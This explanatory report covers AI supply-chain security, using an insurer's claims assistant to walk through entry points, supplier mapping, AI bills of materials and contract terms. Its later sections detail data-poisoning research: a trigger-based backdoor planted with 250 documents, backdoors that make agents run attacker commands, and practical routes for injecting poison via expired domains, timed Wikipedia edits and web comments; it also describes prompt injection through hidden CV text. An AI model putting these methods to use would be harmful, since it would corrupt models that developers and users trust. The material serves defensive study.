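# Securing AI supply chains: where compromise can enter, and which technical and contractual controls fit

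## What an AI supply chain is and how it can be compromised

An AI supply chain is everything from outside suppliers that an AI system depends on: data, models, software, online services, tools, cloud computing and chips. The idea comes from manufacturing and ordinary computing, where a supply chain means all the businesses, people, processes and materials that bring a product from its origin to its user. Plexal and GCSCC, in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), carry that definition over to AI. (Plexal is a British innovation company, and GCSCC is Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre.)

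A compromise is a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability, whether an attacker or an accident caused it. An entry point is a place in the chain where a compromise can come in. Many organisations cannot see their whole chain. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from government, industry and universities, and 78% described their organisation's view of its AI supply chain as limited or partial. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but the result is plausible because the chain is long.

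### One answer, traced back to the chip

Suppose an insurance claims handler asks an AI assistant whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe, and the assistant says it does.

The assistant first fetched the policy from the company's document store using a tool, which is software that lets a model act on other systems. An outside firm may well have written that tool. The request then went through a model proxy (vendors call it an "AI gateway"), software that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. A proxy lets the insurer switch between models without rebuilding each application.

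The proxy sent the question, including the policy text, to a model provider, a company that runs models and charges customers to use them over the internet. The provider's serving software fed the text to the model. Such a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which are learned in training and determine its behaviour. Serving software can also affect the answer. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that operators often convert weights to a lower numerical precision to save memory and time. The converted copy keeps the old name but can give different results in borderline cases.

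A model's weights are learned from training data, which includes web pages, datasets from other firms, and examples that paid workers wrote or labelled. Training and serving both run on computers, often in a cloud company's data centre, with specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The supply chain also includes the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. A driver update that changes how the chip does arithmetic can change a model's outputs even if the model itself stays the same.

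So half a dozen firms may have contributed to one short answer, and each has suppliers of its own. To gauge the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects that companies are known to use. Those projects list 4,664 software packages as dependencies. With the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 projects, nearly four more come from packages that the operator never chose. No company runs exactly this combination, and many run far less of it themselves and rely on a provider to run the rest.

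### The five parts in the official guidance

Joint government guidance uses a shorter list to divide the chain: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The guidance comes from the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October of that year, and the current version dates from March 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the New Zealand edition.

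The data in an AI supply chain includes both the training material and the documents that a finished system consults. An attacker can tamper with either, and a flaw in a dataset spreads to every model that learns from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus recount, no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list all the models to withdraw.

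A model reaches its users as weights plus the files that package them. An attacker can add malicious code to the package or alter the weights to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. The software around the model, such as frameworks and libraries, faces mostly familiar dangers. In 2022, for example, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to a public software repository, where it passed for a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and stole data from the machines of people who installed it.

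Infrastructure and hardware also carry mostly ordinary risks, but AI chips add their own drivers and built-in software. According to Plexal and GCSCC, the chip maker TSMC, on which much of the AI industry depends, was infected in 2018 by malware that came in through an outside supplier.

Third-party services overlap with the other parts of the supply chain. The insurer's proxy, for example, is software if the insurer runs it and a service if the vendor does. A firm that rents a model over the internet is buying data, weights, software and hardware in one bundle, and can inspect almost none of them. For this reason, the eight agencies ask organisations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and to keep an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). An AIBOM is a structured list of the models, datasets, software and services in a system, with their versions and origins.

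### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm to computer systems into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone who should not have it. If the insurer trains a model on customers' letters, an outsider who questions the model skilfully may be able to extract passages from them. Integrity is lost when somebody or something changes data or behaviour that should have stayed the same. For example, a model with a backdoor might approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and the claims desk loses it whenever the model provider has an outage.

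One compromise can do several kinds of damage. Someone who steals the keys from the model proxy may be able to read stored requests, and can also use up the insurer's spending limit so that the insurer's staff get no answers.

### Attack and accident

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. Careless collection can do similar harm through wrong labels, duplicates, or a sample that represents some customers badly. NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies describe poor data as "not an intentional attack", but several of their remedies apply to both problems. They advise organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems and test it before use. They also recommend filtering, which removes random noise and outliers as well as poisoned content. For higher-risk systems, they suggest training several models on different datasets and comparing the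 results, since a model that disagrees with the others may have learned from poisoned or poor data.

The same control can guard against both sabotage and mistakes because it checks the data or the model for problems, whatever their cause. An insurer that retests its assistant every month on a hundred old claims will notice a drop in accuracy before it knows whether sabotage or a botched update caused it.

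Such controls are more dependable against accidents than against attacks, though, because accidents aren't designed to escape detection. A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives its trigger, so it may handle a hundred ordinary claims correctly. An attacker may also tamper with the reference data, which the agencies warn would make a comparison worthless.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

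All of this applies to some extent to any computer system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* describes AI dependency chains as often deeper and less transparent than those of traditional software. They also differ in kind in three ways, each of which limits what the standard controls can do.

Engineers can follow the instructions in an ordinary program's source code, but nobody can reliably determine a model's behaviour from its weights. Weights are numbers shaped by data and chance, and Cesarano and Monperrus hold that inspection alone cannot reveal what they will do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire, is more hopeful. It offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, the small computing units of a network, in models with up to trillions of weights. The AI developer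 Anthropic long aimed to explain its models' mechanisms completely, but its interpretability team has turned towards work with nearer-term safety uses, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what most neurons respond to is not enough to certify that a model has no backdoor, and no such certificate is available to buyers today.

Hashes and digital signatures are two basic controls that work on any file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so a customer can compare the hash of a downloaded model with the one the supplier published. This check catches both swapped files and broken downloads. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved the file. Neither control shows what happened before publication. If an intruder in the supplier's training cluster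 planted a backdoor, the hash will still match and the signature will still be valid. Provenance, a record of where an item came from and what people did to it, can provide some of the missing evidence, but the record is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it.

Ordinary software allows a stronger check, in which an independent party rebuilds the program from its source and sees whether the result is identical. The eight agencies recommend such reproducible builds for models as well. This works for steps without randomness, such as converting a file from one format to another, but not for training. Tiny differences in scheduling and rounding accumulate over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, and a mismatch does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

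The second difference is that data acts partly like code. Training data makes the model what it is, so someone who changes enough of it changes the behaviour without editing any program. Data can also steer a model in use. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is prompt injection. Programmers cured a similar fault in databases by keeping instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model only ever predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no such partition. (The likeness to code is partial because planted text makes a response more likely without guaranteeing it.)

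David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely, and advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do. This applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. He cites the rule that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more access than that party would get. The insurer's assistant reads letters from strangers, so it should not be able to pay claims.

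Lastly, a provider can change a model without the customer installing anything. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists several cases. On 17 October 2026 the company, a Chinese AI developer, put an upgraded model behind the name "deepseek-flash" without changing how customers call it. The new version scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 31.2 for the version of 10 September. Such a large improvement suggests that the model had changed considerably, and a better average does not guarantee that the insurer's own questions still get the answers its staff had checked. In September DeepSeek had given customers four days' notice that it would send requests for its V4 Pro model to a different model, but it dropped the plan in response to user demand.

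Ordinary software tends to fail with an error message or a crash. After a change of model, the replies keep coming and look plausible, so the customer may learn of a problem only from complaints. The usual defence is pinning, which means fixing a component to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. This is straightforward for a downloaded file, since the customer keeps a copy. For rented models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer fixed model identifiers beside names that move to newer versions, as Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they write that customers of rented models have no version selector at all. But a customer who uses a fixed identifier still relies on the provider's promise, because they cannot hash the weights to check that the model is unchanged, or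 keep the version running once the provider retires it.

### The main contract terms

Customers depend largely on the contract for security inside a supplier's own systems. NCSC New Zealand and its partners advise organisations to discuss security with suppliers early and to write requirements into the contract, including limits on using the organisation's data for training. Six contract terms matter most.

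A warranty is a promise that something is true, for instance that the proxy vendor scans each release for malicious code. If the promise is false, the customer can claim compensation for the resulting loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover a specified loss, commonly the cost of claims by outsiders. For example, if policyholders sue the insurer because the proxy leaked their letters, the vendor pays. A liability cap sets the most a supplier must pay under the contract, often based on the fees paid. If the insurer pays $50,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover only $50,000 of a $2 million loss, unless the contract exempts that kind of loss from the cap.

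An audit right lets the customer, or an examiner acting for it, check the supplier's records and controls. A notice duty requires the supplier to tell the customer about an incident, usually within a set time. This matters because the insurer cannot replace stolen keys until it knows about the theft.

A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. The insurer has a contract with the proxy vendor but not with the cloud company that hosts the vendor's service. A flow-down clause requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers, so a cloud company that discovers a breach must tell the vendor, and the vendor must tell the insurer. The insurer usually still cannot sue the cloud company under that arrangement, but it can hold the vendor responsible if it fails to pass the duty on.

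## How an organisation maps its suppliers and entry points

An insurer needs a map of its AI supply chain because it cannot demand notice of incidents from suppliers it does not know about, or pin the version of a component it does not know it uses. The map lists each outside item that a system depends on, what that item can access and who can change it.

For example, the insurer from the previous section has a claims assistant that uses a rented model, a vendor-hosted document store, an open-source model proxy that runs on the insurer's own servers, and two tools. A small software firm wrote the first, a records tool that fetches policies from the document store and adds notes to claim files. The second, a weather tool, queries an outside service to check whether temperatures fell below freezing on the day a pipe burst.

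### The mapping procedure

Mapping begins with a list of every use of AI in the organisation, including those that nobody approved. Plexal and GCSCC found that unapproved use was increasingly common and that employees tend to bypass security policies to work faster. A register of approved software won't show this use, but security staff can search network logs for traffic to known AI services, look through expense claims for subscriptions, and check whether vendors have added AI features to software the organisation already has. They can also ask employees, who will give better answers if there is no penalty for admitting unapproved use. At the insurer, several claims handlers turn out to be pasting customers' letters into a free chatbot to summarise them.

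Next, the mapper traces data and credentials (passwords, keys and the like) in both directions. Following data outwards from the insurer shows who could leak it. Customers' letters, for instance, pass through the proxy to the model provider. Working backwards from an answer shows what could have influenced it. For example, the weather service's replies become part of the text that the model reads, and the same model can add notes to claim files through the records tool. A reply with planted instructions might lead the model to add a false note to a claim. For each credential, the mapper records where it is and what it gives access to.

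The third step is to name each supplier and its suppliers. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, suggests in *Same same but also different* (2025) that organisations record where each item came from, who made or changed it, which datasets trained it and what source code produced it. Some vendors publish lists of their subcontractors, and standard software can list the packages the proxy needs. Where a supplier won't answer, the map should read "unknown" so the gap stays visible.

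The insurer should next work out who can change what without notice. This includes people with whom it has no contract, such as the volunteers who maintain the proxy's packages. It also includes customers, because their letters go into the document store. Some components also have to be changed together. A document store commonly finds relevant passages with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning. Numbers from two different embedding models are not comparable. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if somebody updates the embedding model without rebuilding the store's index, the search keeps running on stale numbers without any obvious error. The map should note such pairs, since package lists don't show them.

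Last, the insurer ranks the entry points. A simple method scores each one from 1 to 3 on the harm a compromise could do, and from 1 to 3 on exposure, meaning how easily a compromise could happen unnoticed. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough order for addressing the entry points.

| Component | Supplier, and its suppliers | Data and credentials within reach | Who can change it without notice | Harm × exposure |
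|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source proxy | Volunteer maintainers; several hundred packages | Every question and answer; the key to the model provider's service | Any maintainer of the proxy or its packages, at the next installation | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Document store | Store vendor; cloud company A; maker of the embedding model | All policies and customers' letters | The vendor; customers, through what they write | 3 × 2 = 6 |
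| Records tool | Small software firm; cloud company A | A key that reads policies and writes to claim files | The software firm, through automatic updates | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Free chatbot (unapproved) | Chatbot company; the rest unknown | Letters that staff paste in | The chatbot company | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Rented model | Model provider; cloud company A; data suppliers unknown | Questions, with extracts from policies and letters | The provider, for instance in its serving software | 2 × 2 = 4 |
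| Weather tool | Weather service; the rest unknown | Dates and postcodes; can put text in front of the model | The weather service | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The scores are judgements, and another mapper might well rate the rented model higher. It gets a 2 for harm because it has no keys to the insurer's systems and a claims handler reads each answer before acting on it. If the insurer later let the assistant approve small claims by itself, the harm score would have to rise.

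A good map also helps an organisation find simple fixes. The insurer can pin the proxy and all its packages to versions it has tested, which reduces that row's exposure to 2. It can restrict the weather tool to passing on only a temperature, so that no text from the service reaches the model. The best fix for the chatbot is to give staff an approved way to get summaries, since a ban alone would probably lead them to hide their use of it.

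### Many suppliers, and the ones they share

Six rows look manageable, but with the suppliers' suppliers the list soon grows. Suppose that it comes to 40 components and that each has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. (The 1% is only an illustration.) If the components fail independently, the chance that any one of them gets through the year safely is 0.99. The chance that all 40 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

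1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

Halving the risk of every component would bring this down to about 18%. Removing 20 of the 40 components would have the same effect and is often easier, because it needs no cooperation from suppliers.

The calculation assumes that the components' risks are independent, which is false if they share a dependency. Suppose that half of each component's 1% risk comes from a single software package that all 40 contain. The chance of at least one compromise in the year then falls to about 19%, because the shared risk counts once instead of 40 times. But about once in 200 years all 40 are compromised together, which would practically never happen if the risks were independent. The average number of compromised components is still about 0.4 a year, but the compromises are concentrated in fewer, much worse years.

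Sharing a supplier can also make a backup ineffective. In the insurer's map, the document store, the records tool and the rented model all depend on cloud company A, so an outage there could stop all three. A second model provider would be little use as a backup if it rented from the same company. Sorting the map by the suppliers' own suppliers is a quick way to find such overlaps.

Shared software is harder to spot than a shared cloud. In the reference system that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, general-purpose software for jobs such as packaging, deployment and monitoring accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the 48 chosen projects, and data collection, training and serving all depend on it. Shared packages can also be missing from the map, which makes the supplier count too low. This happens, for example, when LiteLLM, a proxy that attackers compromised in 2026, is installed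 as a hidden dependency of other software.

### Checking the map against published ones

An organisation mapping its own supply chain will leave things out. Published maps are useful as checklists, and three of them divide the chain differently enough to reveal different omissions.

The eight-agency guidance, which sorts components into five groups, is the easiest to put to a supplier. NCSC New Zealand and its partners attach a key question, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?", to each of ten risks, and a buyer can send these questions out almost unchanged. The guidance also covers malware hidden in a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan. The Oxford taxonomy leaves out this entry point. The guidance is thinnest on third-party services, with a single question about how to avoid risk from a supplier's "poor cyber hygiene". This makes it less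 useful to the insurer, since much of its map consists of services.

Plexal and GCSCC divide the chain into five layers: hardware, compute infrastructure, the AI core (data, algorithms and models), deployment, and integration with users and other systems. The layers are fairly conventional, but their list of eleven "grey zones", where control is split or nobody is clearly responsible, is more useful. These include unapproved AI tools, contractors who label data, devices still in use after their makers have stopped supporting them, and joint projects whose members share models or data without agreeing who manages the risk. The list helps to identify entries like the free chatbot in the insurer's map, which the other two maps are likely to miss. The taxonomy is much vaguer about what to do once a grey zone is found.

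The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is the most detailed map of a system's working parts. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. The paper groups risks into data, model, application and infrastructure, and by whether they arise while someone makes a model or while someone builds it into a product and uses it. Its tables list a mitigation and likely impact for each threat.

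That level of detail covers things that the other two maps leave out. One is the prompt cache, which stores the results of earlier requests so that a service can answer faster. If a provider fails to keep its customers' entries apart, one customer's text may leak to another. Another is the mix of training data that a developer sets, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Anyone who alters those proportions changes the model without touching any of the data. The insurer should ask its model provider about the cache, and can ignore the mix unless it starts to train models. But the coalition's map assumes that a system's builders know what they have built, so it is little help in finding a system that nobody registered.

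The grey zones are therefore most useful to a firm like the insurer in the first step of the procedure, and the coalition's component lists are most useful in the tracing that follows. The firm can send the agencies' questions with its letters to suppliers.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) holds some of the same information as the insurer's map, but in a form that software can search. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, a program can then find every system whose AIBOM lists it. The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the packages in a program.

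The two most important bill-of-materials formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that both are formal standards, ECMA-424 and ISO/IEC 5962 respectively. It also finds that the original formats, designed for software, do not capture datasets and models adequately, which is why both have gained AI extensions.

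A CycloneDX file starts with a format name, a version and a serial number. It then lists components, each with a type, name, version, supplier, licence and, ideally, a hash. Models have their own component type, and a model's entry can contain a model card, which is a structured description of the training datasets, architecture, test results, intended uses and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile with fields including training methods, limitations, energy use and degree of autonomy. A separate dataset profile covers how the data was collected and processed, its known biases and whether it contains personal information. SPDX also records links between entries, such as which dataset a model was trained on.

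The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cyber-security agencies, published voluntary guidance in May on the minimum elements these fields should contain. Its 50 elements are in seven clusters, covering the AIBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. They add to the elements for ordinary software, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners revised in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked much of the G7 list but told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations would struggle to measure many of its elements, or even to agree on what they mean.

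#### How people generate them

The simplest method works from a model's public page. OWASP's generator takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and reads the model's description, licence, configuration and links. It writes what it finds into a CycloneDX file, which therefore leaves out anything the publisher did not write down.

Other tools start earlier. AIGen (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) draws on MLflow, which many developers use to track training runs, and fills in an SPDX file using fixed rules and a language model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) signs an AIBOM that it produces during training, so the record includes hashes of the datasets and details of the environment as they were at the time. This gives the best evidence, but only the organisation that trains the model can do it.

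In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested the simplest method by running the OWASP generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator's built-in completeness score averaged 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Every file got the full 20 points for required fields, which do little more than identify the file. Only 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 files (0.2%) had more than a placeholder there.

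Some of the missing information is probably due to the generator. Fields for intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics were empty in all 97,940 files, although many model pages on Hugging Face discuss these topics. This suggests that the tool does not pick them up, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may have affected the results. The generator is less likely to explain the low figure for datasets, because it did find datasets when publishers declared them in the expected place. Whatever the cause, a buyer who receives an AIBOM should check which fields have real content before relying on it.

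#### What they cannot show

An AIBOM is a set of statements by whoever made it, and signing the file does not make them true. Even a complete and accurate AIBOM does not reveal a backdoor, because it lists the inputs to a model and gives no reliable information about the resulting model.

The list is weakest for rented models. The insurer could fill in the provider's name, the model's fixed identifier and the date. It would have to enter "unknown" for the hash, which the G7 guidance permits when the author of the list has no access to the file. The training data would also be "unknown" unless the provider disclosed it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that providers have reasons to withhold this information: their training methods may be trade secrets, their data licences may forbid disclosure, and disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. They expect that regulation or contracts will eventually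 have to compel some disclosure.

The same researchers object that current proposals describe each item separately and don't link the items into a chain across organisations. That link was missing in the LAION-5B case. A model may have several parents, for example when a developer merges two models or trains a small one to imitate a larger one, and existing record formats handle such cases poorly.

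Permissions are another gap. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for how much a system may decide by itself, and recognised that this would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out. Yet the insurer's ranking depended heavily on the assistant's permission to write to claim files. An AIBOM can supply the components and versions for the map, but people who know how the system works have to supply the rest.

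### How much organisations can see

Evidence on how many organisations have such a map is poor. In a survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 14 of 18 respondents (78%) reported limited or partial visibility of their supply chains. The respondents came from 13 organisations, including GCSCC, and answered before a workshop in September 2025. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere between about 55% and 91%. They were not, because they had all signed up for a workshop on AI supply-chain security. Such people may know their supply chains better than most, or may just be more aware of what they don't know. Five respondents (28%) said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance.

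In a much larger study, also called *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million developer discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained a classifier, which identified 312,868 of these as being about security, and then read and sorted a sample of 753 by hand. Only 320 of the security discussions were linked to an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so an organisation that relies on that catalogue alone will miss most of the security problems developers discuss.

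Of the 1,525 issues coded in the sample, 945 concerned systems and software, 339 concerned outside packages and services, 164 concerned models, and 77 concerned data. Ordinary software security already deals with the kinds of issues in the first two categories, which made up about 84% of the total. Developers often had a remedy for a vulnerable package, but seldom had one for a model that produced harmful output or leaked data.

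The 84% includes 325 issues of incompatibility between components, the largest single category. These cause crashes, and many security teams would call them bugs rather than security issues, but the share is still 80% without them. A more serious problem is that developers report what they notice, such as a crash or a virus warning, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no discussion. The study is good evidence that ordinary faults are common, but it gives little reason to think that AI-specific ones are rare.

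### Whether ordinary software security is enough

Specialists disagree about how well existing software security measures suit AI. Chuvakin sets out Google's view that AI development resembles other software development, so "existing security measures should readily adapt to AI". Google's main candidate is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework in which the system that builds a program also produces a tamper-proof record of the build. Extended to models and datasets, such records would show who trained a model and on what data. A practical argument for this approach is that developers ignore security measures that are hard to use and are more likely to adopt an extension of what they know.

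The Coalition for Secure AI argues the opposite, that AI brings challenges which "traditional security measures alone cannot address". Cesarano and Monperrus go further, arguing that the usual integrity mechanisms do not transfer to AI. In their view, SLSA only moves the problem from the model to whoever vouches for it. They also describe a service whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators re-index the documents, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. Ordinary monitoring of speed and errors shows nothing wrong. To find the cause, the operators would need to have tagged every answer with the version of each component that produced it, which mainstream serving software does not do.

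The two sides largely agree on the facts. Chuvakin acknowledges that AI differs from ordinary software because models are opaque and version control for data is immature, and warns against applying software risk models to AI unchanged. The coalition recommends mostly familiar remedies, such as access controls and signatures against tampering with weights, and two-person review against tampering with a model's source code. The objection to SLSA also applies to ordinary software, where an intruder in the build system can get malicious code signed. However, rebuilding can expose the fraud in a program but not in a trained model.

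The critics are right that a gap remains, but they overstate it when they say that ordinary controls "do not transfer". For the insurer, these controls deal with most of the risk in the proxy and the records tool, which hold the most dangerous keys. They do much less for the document store, because a customer's letter is legitimate input whatever it contains, or for the rented model, because the insurer has no file to check.

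## Training data from the web: the 250-document poisoning experiment

In the insurer's map, the training data behind its rented model is "unknown". Most of it probably comes from the public web, where anyone can write. An outsider who wants to change such a model needs only a way to get text onto pages that the developer will collect, not access to the developer's computers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much text that takes. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

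### The experiment

The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing time. The amount of training data therefore grew with model size, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest.

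The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To separate the effect of model size from that of data, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The team trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, producing 72 models.

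In the test, each model continued 300 clean passages, both with the trigger appended and without it as a control. The team compared the continuations by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking each token from 50 equally likely ones. If the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, the text is noticeably broken.

With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, and output stayed coherent when the trigger was absent. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size. The larger models were, if anything, easier to poison. In Anthropic's published charts, the rise with 250 documents ended at about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones.

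### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's training data, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, yet the backdoor was no stronger in the smallest model. If the backdoor's strength had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

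Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length, and the number would rise with the size of the dataset, so a model trained on more data would be harder to poison. If the number needed stays about the same, larger datasets make poisoning easier because they include more sources where an attacker can plant text. Percentages are then a poor measure of safety, since a dataset that is 99.9998% clean can still contain enough poison for a backdoor.

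The pattern also held for fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. This is closer to what a firm like the insurer might do itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which a trigger unlocked answers to harmful requests. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Their fitted curve implies that three or four extra poisoned examples would offset the hundredfold increase, though they caution that such fits depend heavily on which formulas one allows. When they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in response to a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough at every dataset size they tried.

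### What remains uncertain

Gibberish output is a nuisance and about the easiest behaviour to plant. Anthropic acknowledges that 250 documents may not be enough to plant a more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and that the trend may not continue in larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach one to steal data.

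It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one test, Souly and colleagues took models they had taught to switch from English to German on a trigger, and trained them further to answer German questions in English. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the extra training targeted the behavior the team had planted, which a developer could not do without knowing what the backdoor does. Further training on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

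Two studies from 2026 took up the question of survival with different behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a far more harmful backdoor, which made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. It survived three stages of clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and was stronger in the larger ones. However, this took poison amounting to 0.1% of the training data. With only 2,500 documents, the backdoor very rarely worked. These documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 2025 experiment. An amount of text that reliably taught models to babble thus barely taught one to run a command. (This was a single run, with the weaker of the two kinds of trigger they studied.)

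Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a mild preference for one brand over its rival, with no trigger. In their experiment, later training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether larger models retain more of the poison's effect. One possible reason is that ordinary training examples rarely affect a rule tied to a particular trigger but easily overwrite a general preference.

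Neither study refutes the 250-document experiment or repeats it on larger models. The most reasonable reading is that a few hundred documents can plant a simple fault, but serious misbehaviour takes more poisoned data. Nobody has shown how much more it would take for a frontier model.

### How outsiders get material into a dataset

Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents directly to their own datasets. A real attacker has to get them into someone else's dataset, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

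The first attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, publishers often release a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the listed domains later expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. To see whether people still downloaded images from such lists, they bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

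The second way concerns Wikipedia, where volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. AI developers mostly train on official snapshots of the site instead of the live pages. At the time, the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an attacker could predict roughly when it would reach a given article and edit the article just before. Even if a volunteer soon undid the edit, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, although bans and limits on editing would have lowered the figure in practice. They made no edits and warned Wikipedia before publishing.

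Both methods rely on particular datasets. Graf and colleagues examined a more general one, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that many developers train on. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for one open dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

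0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

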